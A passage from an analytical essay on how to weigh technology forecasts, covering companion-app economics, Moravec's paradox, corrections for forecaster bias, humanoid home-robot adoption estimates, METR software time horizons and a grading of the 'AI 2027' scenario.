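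Character.AI, the best-known companion company, lets users talk to invented characters. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, co-founded it. It had about 20 million monthly users in 2025 but announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of its earlier billion-dollar valuation. A court still has to approve the sale.

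Character.AI's failure doesn't prove that companion software can't be profitable, because the company had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and Shazeer had returned to Google in 2024. But like Moxie's maker, it had to pay for conversations whether or not its users paid. Software is easier to transfer to a new owner than a robot, though, and Character.AI says its service will keep running under its new owner.

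### What a careful forecaster could have known

By the end of 2017, researchers had published early versions of nearly every part of the method behind language agents. In April, OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that it had also learned, without sentiment labels, to track whether a review was positive. The transformer followed in June. The same month, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two clips looked better. In December, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu showed in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that error fell as a power law with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition.

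The four papers together gave readers good reason to expect steady progress with language. But their results were separate, and none involved a program that could answer ordinary questions, so any confident date for good conversation would have been a guess. A sensible forecast in 2017 would have been a 50% chance within ten years, close to what respondents to the 2016 survey gave for many language tasks.

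The evidence was much better by the middle of 2020. OpenAI had published its scaling law and then GPT-3, which could attempt a new task given a few examples in its instructions. When OpenAI asked people to tell short news articles written by GPT-3 from human ones, they were right about 52% of the time. A careful forecaster could have concluded that programs would soon write fluently on almost any subject, and that the next models would be better if someone paid to build them. It was still unclear how often the models would be wrong, or whether the public would want them.

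By then, good evidence also suggested that robots would take longer. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, but it succeeded with the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, and in 2021 its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said a lack of data had held the work back, while other fields had plenty. It was therefore easier in 2020 to predict that language agents would arrive before robots than to predict when either would arrive.

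### Moravec's observation as a forecast

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility." He argued that animals had evolved to see and move well over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was recent, and that people found it hard because they were not very good at it.

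Read as a forecast, Moravec's rule was more accurate than the 2016 survey on one important comparison. Folding a shirt is easy for most people and writing a history essay is not, so the rule implies that AI would manage the essay first, which it did. The researchers surveyed had expected shirt folding to come first. The rule also fits the simulated humanoid that could add on an abacus but could not load a washing machine.

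It did less well on the two skills he named. Software learned to recognise speech and label images in the 2010s, and robots now run faster than people. Handling objects has remained difficult the longest. His best-known sentence doesn't mention that skill, but his evolutionary argument covers it.

Someone applying the rule to conversation in 2016 could have defended either of two opposite forecasts. Small children chat without effort, so conversation should be among the hardest skills for a machine, and the chatbots of the 2010s seemed to confirm this. But language is also very recent in evolutionary terms, which should make it one of the easier skills. Neither forecast accounts for how much of a skill people have already recorded, and people had recorded far more of their language than of any manual skill.

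Moravec's famous remark about one-year-olds has no date either. But in a 1998 article, he extrapolated trends in computing and predicted that cheap machines would have enough processing power to match the human brain in the 2020s. His estimate of the processing power required is open to dispute, but a forecaster who wanted to know when language software might advance quickly would have learned more from that extrapolation than from the remark.

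## How much weight to give forecasts made now

We can use the record of the 2010s to make a rough assessment of a new forecast. We first sort the forecast by type, then correct it for the errors in similar past forecasts, and finally combine it with forecasts from other sources. Many of the numbers below are our own judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own and see what changes.

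### Sorting and correcting a forecast

Four questions do most of the sorting:

- Is it a capability forecast or an adoption forecast?
- Does it come from a survey, an analyst, a seller, or an individual with a public record?
- How many years ahead does it look?
- Does each new user need a new machine?

The third question matters because the language forecasts from the 2016 survey looked bad after six and a half years but fairly good after ten. The fourth separates apps such as ChatGPT from robots such as Jibo.

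A seller's delivery date is the easiest forecast to correct. The promised time can be multiplied by the slippage factor of similar promises, which had a median of about 1.3 for the four home robots of the 2010s and was 2.2 for Jibo. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now plans to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027 and blames the robot's hands, durability and AI for the wait. If late 2027 means December, Tesla was promising delivery in 14 months. A factor of 1.3 would move the date to April 2028, and 2.2 would move it to May 2029.

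Past results give a range for judging an analyst's sales forecast. Among the unit forecasts we could score, excluding ABI's for drones, actual sales were from about a third of the forecast to about one and a half times it (log ratios of about −1.1 to +0.4).

Probabilities are easier to correct as log-odds:

L(p) = ln (p ÷ (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, and 1% has −4.6. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, then:

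L(q) = a + b × L(p)

The number a moves every forecast up or down, and a value of b below 1 makes forecasts less extreme. Setting a = (1 − b) × L(r) then pulls them towards a base rate r, which is how often such things happen.

The 2016 survey gives a rough value of *a* for language. The researchers in effect expected AI to achieve 2.7 of the ten language tasks by February 2023. It achieved six, so *a* = L(0.6) − L(0.27) = +1.4. Researchers who gave dates in effect expected AI to achieve 1.9 of the three physical tasks within ten years. It achieved one, so *a* for physical tasks is −1.2.

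Those corrections are too large for such thin evidence. If the tasks' outcomes had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the ten language tasks would carry only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and the three physical tasks as much as 1.5. A common remedy is to multiply each correction by n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of independent cases and k is a number that a more sceptical reader would set higher. With k = 2, which is a guess, the corrections shrink to +0.7 and −0.5. An expert forecast of 50% then becomes 67% for a language task and 38% for a task that involves handling objects.

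The last step is a weighted average of the corrected probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

We could give more weight to sources with lower Brier scores, but most sellers and banks have none. Economists who combine forecasts often find that equal weights do about as well as fitted ones, so we need a definite reason to weight sources unequally. One such reason is that one source borrowed from another. Bank of America's forecast of the humanoid market cites data from the research firm Counterpoint (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*), so the two should not count as fully separate opinions.

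### Humanoids in a tenth of American homes by 2030

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks links to an unnamed chief executive of a humanoid maker saying that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030. This forecast is about adoption, was made by a seller, looks about five years ahead, and would require each of those households to get a new machine. On all four questions, it belongs with the least reliable forecasts of the 2010s.

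The United States has roughly 135 million households, so the claim requires about 13.5 million robots. Global humanoid robot installations reached 16,000 in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Makers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), and over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That makes more than 38,000 in the first three quarters, the figure in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

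Other firms count fewer humanoid robot shipments. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's count of just over 13,000 for 2025 and Morgan Stanley's forecast for China in 2026. A Shanghai Stock Exchange news item (2026) gives Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030, and the research firm IDC (2026) has its own forecast.

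| Forecaster | Market | Robots in 2026 | Robots in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | China | 28,000 | 446,000 |
| Counterpoint | World | Over 50,000 | Not given |
| TechNode's report | World | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| IDC | World | Not given | Over 510,000 |
| Bank of America | World | 90,000 | 1.2 million |

Bank of America's forecast is the highest, with humanoid shipments rising from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. If they grew at a steady percentage rate, about 2.4 million humanoids would be sold worldwide over those five years. Even if each went to a different American home, fewer than 2% of households would have one. If sales were one and a half times that total, matching the largest underestimate in the record, the share would be 2.7%.

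For the forecast to come true, worldwide shipments would have to multiply by 3.75 every year from 50,000 in 2026 until 2030, even if every robot went to an American home. Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, so a single year of such growth is less far-fetched than it sounds. But if a tenth of the robots went to American homes, which is still a generous assumption, shipments would have to grow almost sevenfold every year. By comparison, launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year over eight years, which Brooks calls "very high" for a complex technology.

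Hardly any of today's humanoids go to homes. Of the humanoids Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, data collection and research, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. That leaves at most 3%, or about 660 robots worldwide, for all other uses, including homes.

### The home humanoids now on sale

The best-known home humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. According to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026), it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit, and the first American homes were due to get one in late 2026. In October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that a person in a virtual-reality headset operates it. The same month, NEO made TIME's list of the year's best inventions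 (*1X Neo*, 2026), as Jibo had in 2017.

Remote operators might be a sensible way to start, because they also collect training data, but they would be very hard to provide for a tenth of American homes. If each of the 13.5 million robots in those homes needed an hour of help a day, their makers would have to staff about 1.7 million eight-hour shifts a day.

Other sellers disagree about the timing. Brett Adcock of Figure expected humanoids to work unsupervised for several days in unfamiliar homes in 2026, according to OODA Loop. A manager at a rival called Humanoid told Sifted that the company would sell to industry first and move towards households "probably starting from 2030". Another seller expects a tenth of American homes to have a humanoid by that year.

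The critic Gary Marcus predicted in 2025 that in 2026 domestic humanoids would be "all demo and very little product". That looks right for the two he named, Tesla's Optimus and Figure's robot. Omdia counted at most a few hundred robots from each company in 2025. Chinese makers had a 97% share in the first half of 2026, which leaves fewer than 600 robots for all other companies combined.

### What Brooks expects by 2036

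Brooks thinks the chief executive's claim is implausible. He lists 12 things that believers have to accept, several of them about the present. He writes that humanoids run for minutes on a battery, can't recharge themselves or get up after a fall, and are unsafe to stand near when they walk. The trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in November weakened his first point, that humanoids had shown no practical work.

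He also writes that "absolutely no technology" has come close to spreading at the rate these companies claim. That is an overstatement, at least for reaching a tenth of American homes in five years, since tablets and smart speakers each did so in about three. But those devices cost a few hundred dollars or less and worked when they went on sale. Robot vacuums, the most successful home robots so far, probably took about 18 years to reach a tenth of homes, counting from the first Roomba in 2002.

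In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks makes forecasts that run to 1 January 2036. He says that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new types of mechanical system. He argues that the danger grows roughly with the cube of a robot's weight, and that makers are therefore building lighter robots, which are too weak to support an elderly person.

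The other four predictions are about different technologies. Brooks expects the successful quantum computers to be specialised machines that imitate physical systems, and thinks the success of self-driving cars in America will depend on Waymo and Zoox. He expects several possible replacements for today's artificial neurons to emerge, but no clear winner. He thinks progress in language models will depend on tracing outputs to the data behind them and building mechanisms that keep the models under control.

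None of the five includes a number, and what counts as "pathetic" will be a matter of opinion in 2036. What counts as "humanoid" may be too. Brooks expects successful robots to have wheels, and some to have one arm or three, while everyone still calls them humanoids. This has already begun. Galbot, third in Counterpoint's ranking of humanoid makers, launched a robot with wheels and two arms in January.

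### The humanoid forecast under different weights

To combine these views, we express each as a probability. We read the seller's claim as 90%. We set the base rate at 1% because no social robot of the 2010s came close to being in a tenth of homes. With b = 0.2, the correction lowers the seller's 90% to 4%. We count the banks as one source and put their probability at 1%, because their own sales forecasts rule the claim out. We put Brooks's at 0.5%.

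On the same question for 2035, Morgan Stanley forecasts that 10% of American households could own a humanoid, or about 15 million robots, according to Richard van Hooijdonk. Lichtenberg, summarising Bank of America's forecast, calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story". We read these as probabilities of 50% and 10%, which average 30%. We give Brooks 2%, and correct a seller's 95% with a base rate of 5%, which leaves 15%.

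| Weights | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, with the seller taken at its word | 31% | 42% |
| Equal, with the seller corrected | 2% | 16% |
| Seller 10%, banks 40%, Brooks 50% | 1% | 14% |
| Seller 30%, banks 60%, Brooks 10% | 2% | 23% |

For 2030, the weights hardly matter once we correct the seller's forecast. The uncorrected average of 31% shows the danger of averaging forecasts before checking their arithmetic, because one confident source can outweigh two that did the calculations.

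For 2035 the answer depends mostly on what Morgan Stanley meant by "could". If we take it to mean a 20% chance instead of 50%, the third row falls from 14% to 8%. We lean towards the lower figure because banks' forecasts of this market already look unreliable. If the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, and Bank of America's March forecast will have been too high, with a log ratio of −0.51 after only nine months. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 28,000 for China looks too low, though it may leave out exports and robots that makers keep for their own use.

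Like the robot federation, Counterpoint may get a total right for the wrong reasons. It expects a cumulative total of more than 100,000 humanoids by 2027, which should be easy to reach at the present rate. But it expects logistics, manufacturing and car making to account for 72% of that year's installations. Manufacturing and logistics together accounted for 18% in the first half of 2026, and Eastmoney reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

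### Eight hours of software work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a software task a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do each task, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's "80% time horizon" is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 80%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey asked when this horizon would reach eight hours and how long the longest horizon would be by the end of 2026. These are the median answers.

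| Group | Eight hours at 80% success | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With almost eight months left in the year, that result had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came within 25 minutes of the other two medians.

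Newer models have almost certainly passed all three. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of the preview, solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and did so well that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked.

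The pace of growth suggests how far off the survey was. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, though its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours in May to eight hours in late October 2026 and about 12 hours by the end of the year. The experts' median of 3.4 hours would then have a log ratio of ln(12 ÷ 3.4) = +1.26.

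The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's old estimate, but going from 3.4 hours to eight by the end of 2030 means doubling about every three years. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or METR to run out of suitable tasks. They may also have answered the second question without thinking of the first, as the researchers in 2016 seem to have done.

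### What the procedure would have said in May

Suppose someone had used the procedure in May 2026 to estimate the chance of an eight-hour horizon by the end of 2027. The survey's medians don't give that chance directly. If we assume that the milestone was equally likely to arrive in any month, a group whose median is m months away gives it this chance within t months:

1 − 0.5^(t ÷ m)

With t = 20, that gives 22% for the experts, 35% for the superforecasters and 9% for the public. The assumption is crude, because a horizon grows step by step, but it lets us compare weights. We also treat the trend as a separate source and give it 90%, because the horizon would have reached eight hours in time even if the doubling time had stretched to 14 months.

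| Weights and correction | Chance by end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Three groups equally, no correction | 22% |
| Experts and superforecasters equally, no correction | 29% |
| The same, with the reduced language correction (+0.7) | 45% |
| The same, with the full correction (+1.4) | 62% |
| Half on the trend, half on the 45% | 67% |

The answers range from 22% to 67%, so the weights matter a great deal here. Including the trend and correcting for past errors each change the answer more than dropping the public does. Developments since May suggest that all five figures were too low.

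A model with an eight-hour horizon would not necessarily be able to do someone's job for a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear rules for success, and that the human times come from people new to the project. Messier work is harder for the models. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. A prediction of how many companies will hand over whole jobs to models is an adoption forecast, and needs evidence other than the horizon.

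In forecasts of how long AI models can work autonomously, the success rate matters as much as the length of the task. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. When METR added the Mythos preview to its results in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that the preview could already complete tasks of about that length half the time. Schrittwieser was therefore right at a 50% success rate, but at 80% the preview fell well short of eight hours.

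The main difficulty with such forecasts may soon be measuring whether they came true. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A forecast about a time horizon in 2030 could become impossible to resolve because nobody has long enough tasks to test it.

### Forecasters who expected too much of software

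The 2026 survey panel was too cautious, but other recent forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and concludes that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

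The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The group expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. Respondents to a separate survey also predicted too high a score, 88% by the end of 2025, when the result was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

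The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate. That seems right to us, and it also makes the group's own forecast look worse.

To update the scenario, the group divides the predicted time by the observed pace:

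new time = predicted time ÷ pace

The start and end of 2027 were 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the events forecast for 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A pace of 0.65 equals a slippage factor of about 1.5, slightly worse than the median for home robots in the 2010s.

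The scenario's pace implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Doubling every four months would give 12 hours, and the experts' median was less than a third of that. Adding the same correction to every forecast about language software would therefore be a mistake. The +0.7 correction comes from a broad survey of researchers and suits other broad surveys, but it would worsen the forecasts of people who already expect very fast progress.

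Individuals who publish bold short-term predictions also tend to be too early. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata grades AI predictions every year, and she found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated progress. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best model got about 37%. She warns that people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable predictions, and she marked one of her own as wrong for underestimating progress.

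### Three objections

The 2010s arguably offer too few independent cases to fit any weights. The outcomes of many language forecasts depended on one product, ChatGPT, and the slippage factors come from four robots. The corrections are therefore weak, so we cut them by half or more. The humanoid forecast for 2030 doesn't rely on them much, because it fails on the banks' own sales figures. The language forecast does rely on them, and a reader who rejects the 2010s record entirely should use the uncorrected 29% or rely more on the trend. New cases arrive every year, and the 2026 survey and "AI 2027" are already useful ones.

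Another worry is that these weights penalise robot forecasts just as robot learning is changing. General language models became much better at controlling robots during 2026, and humanoid shipments tripled. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, says the industry is close to its "ChatGPT moment", which he defines as about 80% success at tasks in unfamiliar places (Jungco, 2026, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near ‘ChatGPT Moment’*). A day later, a headline on Fortune's *Home robots* page reported him as saying that robots were "still years" away from it.

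Even with an 80% success rate, a robot that attempted ten chores a day would fail at about two. But the objection is reasonable for dates after 2030. Giving Brooks only a tenth of the weight, as in the last row of the humanoid table, raises the chance for 2035 to 23%. The best protection is to decide in advance what evidence would change the weights. We would drop the physical correction if a company sold a robot that did household chores for a year without remote operators and most of its customers kept paying. A robot that ran faster or a better demonstration would not be enough.

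The third objection is that "trust software, doubt hardware" is a rule drawn from a single decade and, stated this simply, doesn't fit even that decade. Some hardware forecasts were accurate. The robot federation was about right on household robots from 2016 to 2019, and the researchers got the date of the 5 km race right. In software, Apple's promise of conversation came true 11 years late, and "AI 2027" shows that forecasts can still be too fast.

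The sorting questions are more defensible because they rest on the cost of building a machine for each user and the shortage of training data for robots, as well as on scores. Those reasons would have applied in the 1990s too. But they could stop applying if robots learned to handle objects mostly from text and video, or if households bought robots for some other reason and makers could then add new skills by software. In that case, home robots would gain new abilities much as phones do, and forecasts about them should be treated more like forecasts about software.
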